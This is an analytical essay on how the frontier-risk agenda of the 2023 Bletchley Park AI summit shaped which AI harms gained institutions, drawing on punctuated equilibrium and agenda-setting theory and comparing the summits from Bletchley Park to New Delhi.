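# How the narrow framing of international AI summits shapes which risks gain institutions

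## What the AI summits are and which risks the first one chose

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. Ministers and heads of government attend, along with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the host country largely sets the agenda. The United Kingdom held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and focused it narrowly on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, above all misuse and loss of human control. Three more summits have followed, and a fifth will take place in Geneva in June 2027.

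| Place | Dates | Host | Official name | Stated theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Risks of frontier AI, chiefly misuse and loss of control |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | Republic of Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation, inclusivity |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Public service AI; future of work; innovation and culture; trust in AI; global governance |
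| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | India-AI Impact Summit | "Welfare for All, Happiness of All" |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

Safety was the only priority just once, at the first summit. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists it alongside innovation and inclusivity, and the word "safety" had been dropped from the summit's title. None of the five themes in the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) is dedicated to safety. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity, and that the real subject was AI adoption. The Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists three pillars for India's meeting, People, Planet and Progress. Afterwards, Mann ki Baat's *India AI Impact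 Summit 2026* (2026), an Indian government publication, praised the event for moving "beyond the abstract fears of artificial intelligence". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) takes a middle course, pairing prosperity with "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

A week after the Bletchley Park summit, two of the people who ran it answered questions from members of parliament, as recorded in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, said that "we set a lot of the tram lines by hosting the first one". Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, was more cautious. He said Korea and France had agreed to host the next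 meetings as AI safety summits, but would decide the focus themselves. The hosts clearly did choose their own themes, so if the first summit set a lasting direction, it must show in what governments built after 2023 rather than in what they discussed.

### Frontier AI, a moving target

Companies used the term "frontier AI" before governments did. OpenAI coined it in a white paper of 6 July 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft then adopted it for a new industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They applied it to large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The British government borrowed the term but defined it differently, as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present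 in today's most advanced models".

Read literally, the companies' definition covered no model then on the market, since no existing model exceeds all existing models. The government's definition added the word "match," so it covered the best systems of the day. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, gives as examples the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. It leaves out AlphaGo, AlphaFold and DALL·E 3, powerful systems that play a board game, predict protein structures and draw pictures, because none of them can perform as wide a variety of tasks.

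Critics had objected to the term before the government adopted it for the summit. In July 2023 Andrew Strait, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that shut existing models out of governance, regulation and attention. Others suspected the companies of trying to steer regulation away from their current products and towards future ones. The complaint about existing models is weaker against the government's wording than against the companies', but the complaint about a moving target applies to both. Whether a model counts as frontier depends on how it compares with its rivals, so it stops counting when better ones arrive, even if millions of people still use it and nobody has corrected its faults. An older, specialised system, such as one that scores loan applications, never qualifies.

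A reasonable reply is that the definition has to change as models advance. Clifford told the committee that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, and that he expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times the investment. Neither the government nor the developers could tell in advance what those models would be able to do. A fixed list of systems would have missed the ones that worried him. But a definition suited to concerns about the next model is a poor fit for the harms of models and algorithms already in use, and the choice of term settled much of the agenda before anyone had picked a risk.

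### What the scope document put first and what it left to others

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023. Days earlier, hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed a one-sentence letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Doom Is on the Agenda* (2023), a Washington Post report republished by ITPro Today. On 4 September, when Clifford and the other representative, Jonathan Black, were just beginning talks with other countries and some of the AI companies, the UK government published five objectives, starting with a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. This first statement gave access to information that could undermine biosecurity as its example of a danger and did not mention loss of control.

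*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the summit, fixed its scope. It was first published on 25 September, and its five objectives are word for word those of 4 September. Other governments may have influenced much in the talks that followed, including the wording of the summit's declaration, but the UK set the scope itself.

The document defines AI safety very broadly, as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms can be deliberate or accidental, can affect one person or the whole world, and can be physical, psychological or economic. By this definition, a biased hiring tool is a safety problem. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, asked Clifford about something very similar, and Clifford agreed that bias was a safety risk.

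The narrowing comes after the definition. Officials first singled out a "small set of potential harms" that were most likely to arise at the frontier, with room for a few specialised systems that have dangerous capabilities of their own. From that set they chose two categories:

- Misuse, in which AI helps someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, develop a dangerous technology or interfere with a critical system.
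- Loss of control, in which an advanced system does not act in line with human values and intentions.

The government chose priorities within AI safety, without claiming that bias or misinformation lay outside it. It said misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes that are underway", together with each country's domestic policy. The processes it named were those of the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies), the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), the Council of Europe, and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. At home it pointed to its own white paper on AI regulation. Officials wrote that the summit should complement this work, not duplicate it, and denied that they meant to play down the wider risks. They also cited urgency, since developers might soon release far more powerful models, by default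 to a wide range of users, and governments had not yet discussed internationally what to do.

This is a fairly strong argument for a division of labour. The CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* supports part of it: the existing dialogues either dealt mainly with other aspects of AI or consisted of advanced economies. A new meeting could include countries outside these groups. Nine of the countries at Bletchley Park, among them China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or GPAI.

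But Kenya and Nigeria had no seat in those three forums, so leaving bias and job loss to those forums excluded both countries from the discussion. The domestic half of the argument was also weak. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, pointed out that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". The argument also depended on the other forums actually doing the work, and in September 2023 nobody could know whether they would.

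Several critics, including Edwards, responded within hours of publication. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested other priorities, including electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, noted the complaints about a "narrow cast list" and a "doom-laden focus" but thought Sunak deserved credit for attempting global leadership.

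### A hundred guests and a fourth roundtable

The government capped attendance at around 100, saying the discussion had to be small and focused. Clifford split the places roughly among ministers, chief executives of AI companies, academics and civil society, according to his post covered in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Ministers from 28 countries came. Of the 40 industry and related organisations on the published list, 20 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

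The summit's guest list was short, but it was more mixed than complaints about exclusion might suggest. The attendance list published by the UK government includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had attacked the summit's scope, as well as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaign on the harms of present systems. It also includes the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for AI Safety, which concentrate on extreme risks. Mian told the committee that the supposed split between the two camps was "massively oversold". But CSIS observed that most of the civil society organisations in town met at the British Library because they had not been invited to the summit.

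The summit programme did include societal harms. The UK government released it on 16 October, three weeks after the scope document. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered the integration of frontier AI into society, which meant election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. A government press release from the week before the summit, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, presented this as something the meeting would "also include". The timing makes the fourth roundtable look like a concession to the critics. Clifford disputed reports that the government had excluded the subject, and told the committee that staff had opened one roundtable with a demonstration of bias in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's cues suggested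 a working-class background.

The UK government also heard from people outside the summit's hundred attendees, at 24 events it organised or joined beforehand. According to the government, participants in these events broadly agreed with the choice of frontier risks. They also raised deepfakes, jobs and discrimination, and noted that some of these dangers did not come only from frontier AI. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) records a blunter warning from one official event, that focusing on speculative long-term risks might weaken public confidence that present risks were being addressed.

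The fourth roundtable covered only the social effects of frontier models. Four further sessions that day dealt with what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. Their published descriptions concern the risks and safety of frontier AI, and none has societal harms as its subject. US Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London on the first day, gave the example of an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, which need not be a frontier model, and asked whether that was not existential for him.

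The UK government kept the ranking in the chair's statement, which used firmer language for some risks than for others. Participants "recognised" misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing. On wider societal issues, the statement reported only "substantive discussion" and "suggestions" that these risks might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality.

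### From an agenda to an institution

Institutions outlast a summit's two-day programme. An institution here means a lasting body, rule or recurring process with a mandate (a written statement of what it is to work on) and, usually, staff and money. The Bletchley Declaration, which the attending countries signed, does not qualify by itself. Clifford described it to the committee as a communiqué that creates no formal obligations. The British AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, does qualify. The summit series is a borderline case, since it recurs but every host rewrites its purpose.

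The claim to test is that the choice of September 2023 helped to decide which AI harms now have institutions working on them. It is a causal chain:

1. The host puts frontier risks at the top of the agenda.
2. Governments agree on a text that keeps that order.
3. Some of them found bodies to act on it.
4. The mandates of those bodies give frontier risks the central place.
5. Money follows the mandates.
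6. Rules, in company policies or in law, take over the same list of dangers.
7. Societal harms lose attention, money or institutions as a result.

Any of these links could fail even if the others hold. A government might found a body and then widen its mandate. Before the summit, the British government promised that its new institute would examine social harms such as bias and disinformation as well as cyber and biological dangers. Legislators might draw their list of risks from another source.

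The order of events makes it harder to argue that the summit's agenda led to Britain's AI Safety Institute. Mian told the committee that Ian Hogarth had arrived about six months earlier to chair the taskforce that became the institute. The institute's origins therefore predate the scope document and fall at about the time the summit was announced. The alarm of spring 2023 could have produced both the agenda and the institute, in which case the agenda may have had little effect.

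The seventh link is the most contentious and needs its own evidence. New bodies for frontier risks might take nothing from work on discrimination or jobs, and might even bring more attention to AI harms in general. Showing crowding out would require evidence that societal harms lost ground and that the gains for frontier risks were the cause. Just after the summit, CSIS found that civil rights and labour groups were already worried that policymakers were abandoning their causes. The agenda gave them reason to worry, but the new institutions had barely opened, so their fear could not yet be confirmed.

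## How attention turns into lasting institutions: agenda-setting and punctuated equilibrium

Political scientists have studied the early steps in this process for decades, mostly in the United States and on subjects far removed from AI. They use the term agenda-setting for the process by which some problems, but not most, get the attention of people with the power to decide. The most influential account is punctuated equilibrium, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and extended in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). The name comes from a 1972 model of evolution by the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, in which species barely change for very long periods and then change fast. In Baumgartner and Jones's account, policy on most subjects hardly changes for years and then changes abruptly.

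### Why policy stands still and then jumps

Governments face far more problems than ministers, legislators and senior officials can think about at once, and Baumgartner and Jones start from this scarcity of attention. Most subjects usually stay with small groups of specialists: the officials who run a programme, the industry it affects and the few legislators who follow it. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones (2006), in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, describe these groups as working with little public attention and changing policy only in small steps.

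A group of this kind stays in charge partly because of the policy image, the shared understanding of what the problem is. If people think of nuclear power as a cheap source of electricity, they leave it to engineers and energy officials. If they think of it as a danger to everyone living near a reactor, then safety regulators, courts and local governments have a claim on it too. A body with authority to decide on a problem is called a policy venue. Image and venue reinforce each other because the image suggests who is competent, and the people in charge keep describing the problem in terms that suit them.

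While that lasts, negative feedback dominates. A complaint produces a small adjustment, the pressure eases, and things return roughly to where they were. Positive feedback begins when critics take a new image of the problem to a venue that has not dealt with it before. Members of that venue hold hearings, the hearings draw journalists, and the coverage draws in more politicians, so each step makes the next easier. Nuclear power is a central case in the 1993 book. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission, one joint committee of Congress and the industry ran it almost by themselves. Once opponents had redescribed it as a safety and environmental issue, other committees, courts and state regulators took it up, and by the late 1970s the original arrangement had gone.

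In their 2005 book, Jones and Baumgartner gave more weight to friction, the difficulty of turning attention into decisions. Some friction is cognitive. Leaders refuse to see that anything needs to change, out of ideology or loyalty to the groups that benefit from the status quo. The rest is institutional, and comes from features like unanimity rules, second chambers or a large membership. Friction delays change and also makes it more abrupt when it comes. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (2009), Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues compare it to the friction between tectonic plates, which lock together while strain builds up and then slip all at once, so a violent earthquake needs no sudden extra push. Similarly, governments underreact to a growing problem until it crosses some threshold, and then overreact to make up for lost time.

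According to Baumgartner and colleagues, that threshold can drop for subjects close to one that already has the government's attention, as happened in the United States with anything connected to the "war on terror". It can also rise when a war or an economic crisis leaves the government little time for anything else. These effects would work in opposite directions on the harms that the Bletchley Park summit left to others, so we cannot tell from the theory alone whether attention to frontier risks crowded those harms out.

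### What a burst of attention leaves behind

Baumgartner and Jones argued in 1993 that a brief burst of politicians' attention matters largely because it creates institutions that outlast it. An agency founded at the height of concern has staff, a budget line, a legal duty and people who depend on its work, and none of these disappears when the newspapers lose interest.

According to the 2009 study, once a problem crosses the threshold, the government may start to measure it systematically and set up a specialised agency. Several forces then keep the arrangement in place: money already spent, multi-year budget commitments, officials who have come to care more about the means than the end, and bureaucratic inertia. As a result, governments are slow to let go of old problems, even after the problem that justified an agency has eased, just as they are slow to notice new ones.

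Some evidence supports this. Across dozens of series of government activity in three countries, Baumgartner and colleagues found that large increases in attention or money were more extreme than large decreases. But the series record elections, news stories, bills, laws and budgets, and none measures how many agencies exist or how long they last, so the study only indirectly supports the claim that the bodies themselves endure.

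In *Punctuated equilibrium in the energy regime complex*, Jeff Colgan, Robert Keohane and Thijs Van de Graaf found a similar pattern among international institutions. Over the four decades they studied, the overlapping bodies that deal with energy went through periods of standstill broken by periods of innovation, with little sign of gradual change.

The institutions a government creates during a burst of attention depend a good deal on which proposals are already prepared. John Kingdon, an American political scientist writing in 1984, described three largely independent streams: problems that people worry about, proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood. Major change becomes possible when all three meet, which he called a window of opportunity. Windows are short, so a proposal usually has to exist before one opens. Advocates therefore spend years getting officials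 used to an idea, which Kingdon called softening up. His model has also been used outside national politics. *The politics of agenda setting at the global level*, an interview study, draws on it to examine how the International Labour Organization came to adopt its Decent Work Agenda.

Britain in 2023 fits Kingdon's description rather well. The extinction letter supplied the problem, and a prime minister keen to lead supplied the politics. The proposal was partly in place, because officials could turn an existing government taskforce into an AI Safety Institute. Ministers had no comparable body for algorithmic discrimination or job loss to announce at the summit.

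### Power over what never gets discussed

In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that controlling which issues get attention is a form of power. Some researchers at the time tried to find out who ran American cities by checking who won contested decisions in the city council or the school board. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this captures only one of power's "two faces". The other is the power to settle which alternatives come up for decision at all. A group that keeps a grievance off the agenda never has to defeat it in a vote. E. E. Schattschneider had made a similar point in 1960 about the power to decide how far a conflict spreads and who gets drawn into it.

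Non-decisions are hard to study because they leave few traces. The Bletchley Park summit is easier to study than most cases, since the British government published what it was leaving to other forums and why. That openness counts against the more sinister reading of its motives, but it matters more whether those forums had the authority and the will to decide anything. If a government sends a problem to a body that can only issue recommendations, the people harmed by the problem end up roughly where an outright refusal would have left them, even if the officials involved sincerely believed in a division of labour.

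Baumgartner and Jones's notion of image helps explain why the choice of risks also implied a kind of institution. The summit's hosts described the main dangers as properties of a small number of very advanced models, which experts might detect through testing. Anyone who accepts that description will want a laboratory with clearance to examine models, while someone who sees the main danger in a landlord's or an employer's use of a mediocre algorithm will want equality regulators, labour inspectors and courts. A government that later wanted to add discrimination to a testing laboratory's work would find that the laboratory's staff had the wrong expertise.

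### How researchers measure a jump

It is easy to find a dramatic change in almost any history and call it a punctuation. Baumgartner, Jones and their collaborators therefore stopped picking examples and began to count everything. They take all the decisions that a body makes in a year, assign each one to a topic, and work out each topic's share of the total. Then they calculate how much that share changed from the year before:

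change = (new share − old share) ÷ old share

If the environment's share of an organisation's decisions triples from 2% to 6%, the change is (6 − 2) ÷ 2, or +200%. If the share falls back to 2% the next year, the change is (2 − 6) ÷ 6, or about −67%.

The percentage change in a topic's share cannot fall below −100% but has no upper limit, so part of the finding that attention surges faster than it fades must come from this arithmetic. A topic that starts from zero has no defined percentage change, so a new topic enters the statistics only from its second year. Because the measure uses shares, a topic can triple its share without any more decisions if the total number of decisions shrinks by two thirds.

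The next step is to pool the changes for all topics and years in one histogram. If a government responded in proportion to events, the histogram should look like a bell curve. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent influences tends towards a normal distribution. Thousands of mostly unrelated social problems get a little better or worse each year, so changes in what governments need to respond to should be roughly normal overall. Under punctuated equilibrium, the histogram has a tall, thin peak around zero because most topics hardly change in most years. Moderate changes are few, and extreme changes are far more common than in a bell curve.

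Kurtosis measures that shape. The usual version takes each value's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raises it to the fourth power and averages the results. A normal distribution scores 3, and a higher score means more weight in the peak and the extremes. Because of the fourth power, one extreme year can dominate the score. In the American data, bills introduced in the House of Representatives have a kurtosis of about 13 and those in the Senate have 66, although the two chambers deal with much the same subjects.

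Researchers therefore prefer L-kurtosis. Draw four values at random from the data and put them in order, x₁ to x₄. Take the distance between the outer two, and subtract three times the distance between the middle two:

(x₄ − x₁) − 3(x₃ − x₂)

The measure is the average of this quantity over all possible draws, divided by twice the average distance between two random values. It is zero when the data are evenly spread, and it rises toward a limit of 1 as the middle values cluster more tightly and the outer values lie farther away. A normal distribution scores 0.123. Because no value is raised to the fourth power, a single outlier distorts the measure less than it distorts ordinary kurtosis. House bills score 0.21 and Senate bills 0.23.

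Baumgartner and colleagues used this tool to examine 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium, and found that none was normally distributed. They also expected scores to rise from public debate to legislation to spending, since each stage requires agreement from more people. Budgets fit this expectation well, with scores of 0.43 for Danish government spending, 0.48 and 0.54 for the two American budget series, and 0.64 for Belgium. The earlier stages fit less well. American presidential elections and American laws both score 0.25, and Belgian television news (0.31) is more punctuated than Belgian laws (0.29), even though an editor can change topics without a vote. The researchers accept that friction is only part of the explanation, and that imitation and fashion can produce the same pattern. The safest conclusion is that spending stays stable for longer than public debate does,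 and changes by larger amounts when it does change.

### Five organisations, then thirteen

Some international bodies follow the same pattern as national governments, although they have no voters of their own and usually no power to compel anyone. *Stability and change in international policy-making* (Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg, 2017) examined decisions from 1980 to 2015 at five international organisations with broad remits. All five had long stable periods with short bursts of dramatic change. Friction in decision-making helped to explain differences in how punctuated their agendas were, both between organisations and over time.

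The figures here come from a working-paper version of the study by Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues. They collected 18,523 decisions, more than half of them UN General Assembly resolutions, and used a computer to sort them into 16 topics by counting keywords. When they checked the sorting by hand, the two methods agreed on a topic's share to within five percentage points in 78% of cases on average. That margin is rather generous, since most topics had a share below 5%. For the main analysis, they kept each organisation's five biggest topics and combined the rest, which left between 204 and 216 observations per organisation.

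They measured friction by ranking the organisations on how demanding their voting rules were, how many members they had, and how much the members differed in wealth, size, political system and culture. The friction score is the sum of these ranks.

| Organisation | Decisions | Usual way of deciding | Members | Friction score | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2,148 | Qualified majority | 28 | 4 | 0.228 |
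| Organization of American States | 2,161 | Simple majority | 35 | 6 | 0.301 |
| African Union | 846 | Consensus, or two-thirds majority | 54 | 8 | 0.305 |
| Organisation of Islamic Cooperation | 2,851 | Consensus, or two-thirds majority | 57 | 11 | 0.345 |
| United Nations | 10,517 | Mostly consensus in practice | 193 | 13 | 0.355 |
| Normal distribution, for comparison | – | – | – | – | 0.123 |

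The two right-hand columns rise together without exception, with a correlation of 0.93, but there are only five cases. Ranking the organisations by number of members gives exactly the same order, so the comparison cannot show whether the pattern is due to unanimity, size, disagreement or something else that grows with membership.

The study also compares each organisation with its own past, which is a better test because much else stays the same. The UN's score fell from 0.46 to 0.22 after 1991, when the end of the Cold War brought its members closer together. The African Union's fell from 0.39 to 0.20 after it replaced a failing predecessor in 2002. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation's rose from 0.21 to 0.41 after 1991, as it took in new members and its leading states fell out with one another. The EU's stayed the same. Its membership tripled over the period, but it also moved many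 subjects to majority voting, and the two changes seem to have cancelled out.

The Organization of American States fits the theory poorly. Its members became more uniformly democratic, which means less friction on the researchers' index, yet its score rose from 0.28 to 0.32. The researchers point to the leftward turn in Latin America and to quarrels over a free-trade area, neither of which the index measures. This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to find more disagreement among governments once one knows that the theory requires it.

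A later and larger study makes the link with friction much more credible. For *Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)* (Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues, 2023), trained assistants hand-coded 36,987 decisions from 13 organisations. Friction and L-kurtosis again rose together, with a correlation of 0.73, so friction accounts for about half of the variation. Thirteen organisations is still a small sample, but the pattern is probably real, because it held with nearly three times as many organisations and better coding.

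In the same dataset, an average of 47% of an organisation's acts were declaratory, meaning that they stated a position or an aspiration and did not regulate anything. The share of acts without legal force rose from 20% in the 1980s to 48% after 2000. A non-binding declaration is therefore a normal outcome for a summit. The dataset excludes informal groupings like the G7 and G20, because they lack the permanent bureaucracy that defines an international organisation. The AI summits, with a new host each time, are much more like the G7 than the UN, so these findings apply to them only by analogy.

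### Summits of national leaders and foreign policy

The closest parallel in the literature is the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments have met regularly since March 1975. Alexandrova Petrova (2014), in *Agenda Setting in the European Council*, coded the topics of the summits' written conclusions up to 2012. In an article on the summits from 1975 to 2010, she, Marcello Carammia and Arco Timmermans found punctuated equilibrium there too. Meetings of leaders can evidently follow the same pattern as parliaments and bureaucracies.

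Her examples show how leaders' meetings can lead to action. In 2005 the European Council endorsed a common energy market. It then returned to the subject regularly, commented on reports from the European Commission, asked member states to carry out new directives and set a deadline for completion. Youth unemployment took up much of its attention in 2012, and by February 2013 there was a proposal for a Youth Employment Initiative. In both cases the leaders could hand the subject to a permanent civil service able to draft laws, and could ask for a progress report at the next meeting. An AI summit has no equivalent of the European Commission, so each government has to carry out whatever the participants agree on with its own officials and money.

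Alexandrova Petrova also studied the chair's role. Until December 2009, EU member states took turns presiding over these summits, much as countries now take turns hosting the AI summits. She compared the priorities in governments' policy speeches with the summit conclusions to test whether the presiding country used its position to push its national concerns or acted for the common good. EU chairs inherited unfinished business and faced the same colleagues every time. AI summit hosts have much more freedom because they choose the themes and title from scratch and decide who is invited, so if chairs have influence anywhere, they should have it at AI summits.

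Joly and Richter, in *Punctuated equilibrium theory and foreign policy*, apply the theory to diplomacy, where researchers had seldom used it. They examine yearly changes in government attention to foreign policy issues and relate changes in foreign aid budgets to the size of the administrations that handle the aid. The aid comparison is more useful for AI because it treats the organisation that manages the money as part of the explanation for budget changes. A new institute with forty staff and one with four hundred may have very different chances of keeping their budgets when ministers lose interest.

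### What should happen to AI summits if the theory is right

Friction differs enormously from one link of the chain to the next. A host can change a summit's theme more or less by announcing it. A declaration needs the agreement of every country that signs, which favours vague wording. Founding a body takes a minister and a budget, and closing one takes a minister willing to explain why. From this one can derive expectations that the record could contradict:

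1. Summit themes should swing easily, because the host chooses them and needs nobody's vote. The expectation would fail if successive hosts kept to the Bletchley Park order of priorities.
2. Bodies founded while attention was high should still have staff and money after the summits have moved on to other subjects. Closures, or budgets that shrink in step with the summits' interest, would count against this.
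3. Harms outside the first agenda should gain lasting bodies mainly through another venue, such as a parliament, a court or a standing international organisation, or after a crisis. A later, broader summit that founded well-funded permanent bodies for these harms on its own would be a counterexample.
4. Money and law should change less often than declarations, and by larger amounts when they do change. Small, regular adjustments in line with each year's summit would be evidence of a much more responsive system than Baumgartner and Jones describe.

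The expectation about themes is hardly a test, since the official titles and themes already show that it came true. The test therefore depends on the other three expectations.

A body can survive and still drop the work for which its government created it. An AI safety institute that kept its staff but took up different risks would confirm the theory's claim about organisations while undermining the claim that the agenda of 2023 has lasted. Testing both claims therefore requires checking whether the institute still exists and, separately, whether frontier risks still come first in its mandate.

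Baumgartner and Jones's account fits equally well whether the summit or the alarm that preceded it produced the institutes, so even if every expectation comes true, that would not show which did. To tell them apart, one has to look for effects of the summit itself, such as countries that founded a body only because they had been invited, or mandates that copy the wording of the summit's texts.

### Crisis as the other way in

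If excluded problems have to wait for another venue or a crisis, it matters how likely a crisis is to help them. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that global rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. They blame the deadlock on clashing interests, not a lack of foresight. The United States and China both want to win, and neither will accept binding limits. Middle powers fear falling behind, companies control the technology and most of the information about it, and international institutions cannot enforce anything. The researchers conclude that better-designed summits cannot fix this. If they are right, the choice between a narrow and a broad agenda matters fairly little.

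Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis shortens the time for decisions, weakens vetoes and makes doing nothing look worse than cooperating. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, it gives people a new image of the problem and lowers friction at the same time. Wilkinson and colleagues offer several precedents. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to agreement on international norms for nuclear safety. The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Financial Stability Board and new international rules on bank capital. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, governments strengthened their national cyber authorities.

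The precedents are real, but they are mostly cases in which something followed, and a fair test would also count the disasters that left no institution behind. The researchers do include one failure, the disjointed global response to COVID-19, and they concede that crises often produce governance but don't reliably produce good governance. They attribute the difference to preparation, since responses worked best where institutions, experts and monitoring were already in place. COVID-19 doesn't quite fit this explanation, because the World Health Organization had existed for seven decades, so having an existing body seems to help but not to be enough.

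The pandemic also suggests that the window for policy change may open more than once in a crisis, so the first response to an AI disaster might not be the one that lasts. *Evaluating Punctuated Equilibrium Dynamics within a Crisis Context* (Policy & Politics, 2023), which summarises a study of 166 countries over three years, describes small cycles of punctuated policymaking within the pandemic and links them to governments learning from events and copying one another.

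A crisis seems unlikely to bring about institutions for the harms that the Bletchley Park summit left to others. Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind sudden, visible crises, such as frozen markets, autonomous weapons hitting the wrong target, a system escaping human control, or an engineered pathogen. Misinformation might cause one, and they imagine a coup that uses faked videos of national leaders, but discrimination and job loss usually do not. A biased hiring tool turns people down one at a time, and most of them never learn why, so there is no single day when the damage becomes impossible to ignore.

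Existing bodies would also have a head start in a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues sensibly recommend, among other things, giving AI safety institutes formal mandates, money and legal triggers so that they are ready to respond. If governments follow this advice, the organisations that grew out of the concerns of 2023 will be best placed to receive any powers created in the next emergency. The first summit's priorities could then have a second, delayed effect long after later hosts have moved on to other topics. Much would depend on the type of emergency, since a collapse of the banking system would probably put finance ministries and central banks in the lead instead.

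### What four summits cannot show

Nobody can calculate a meaningful L-kurtosis for the AI summits. Four meetings give only three changes per topic, while Lundgren and colleagues had about 200 observations for each of their organisations. The topics also vary between summits, because each host draws up its own categories. AI policy since 2023 is a single policy area with a short record, and Baumgartner and colleagues warn that their method may fail in either case, because the central limit theorem no longer applies and one outside shock can dominate.

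Another difficulty is the short period available for study. Baumgartner and colleagues point out in their 2006 essay that researchers who look at a short period see only half of the pattern, most likely the quiet half, and so conclude that nothing ever changes. With AI the danger is probably the reverse, because the years from 2023 to 2026 may all belong to one burst. If so, it is too early to say what will remain when it ends. An institute that still has its funding after three years is consistent with the theory, but it could still lose that funding in year five.

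The theory also doesn't predict which issue will win. The statistical method identifies punctuations from the shape of a whole distribution, and Lundgren and colleagues say that it does not predict individual ones. The more historical part of the theory, about images and venues, explains particular cases well after they have happened, perhaps too well, since a determined researcher can nearly always find a new image or venue shortly before a big change. An observer in 2022 could not have used the theory to predict that loss of control would appear near the top of the first summit's agenda while deepfakes and job losses went to other forums. That depended on whom the prime minister was listening to in the spring of 2023 and what worried them.

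## What narrow and broad summit agendas produced, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The four AI summits so far differ in almost everything a host can choose, from the guest list to the number of topics. Comparing them is the closest we have to an experiment on narrow and broad agendas, but a poor one, because the host, the year and the government in Washington changed along with the agenda.

The share of each programme devoted to frontier risks depends on how one counts. One workable rule is to count the largest official divisions, which were roundtables at Bletchley Park, themes in Seoul, tracks in Paris and working groups in New Delhi. A division is "mainly" about frontier risks if its central subject is misuse, loss of control or sudden leaps in capability. It is "partly" about them if they are one subject among several, or if it deals with how to respond to them.

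By this rule, three of Bletchley Park's four roundtables on risks were mainly about frontier risks, and four more of the first day's eight roundtables were partly about them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' notes on all eight. The comparison between summits is rough because Seoul's themes were not sessions, and New Delhi's seven working groups were only the official core of a week with hundreds of public events.

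| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions of the programme | 8 roundtables | 3 themes | 5 tracks | 7 working groups |
| Mainly on frontier risks | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly on frontier risks | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Frontier risks in the agreed text | Possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier models | Help with biological or chemical weapons; evasion of human oversight | Praise for the earlier summits' safety work | None |
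| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | About 60 countries and organisations | 91 countries and organisations |
| US, UK and China | All three signed | US and UK signed | China signed | All three signed |
| Main outputs | Scientific report; plan for government testing; £80 million for AI in Africa | Company safety commitments; plan for a network of institutes; promise of risk thresholds | Current AI foundation; investment pledges | Voluntary platforms and principles; company pledges on usage data and languages |
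| Later delivery | Interim report in May 2024, full report in January 2025 | Network launched in November 2024; no common thresholds by the Paris summit | Foundation launched with $400 million | Usage data due by the Geneva summit |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

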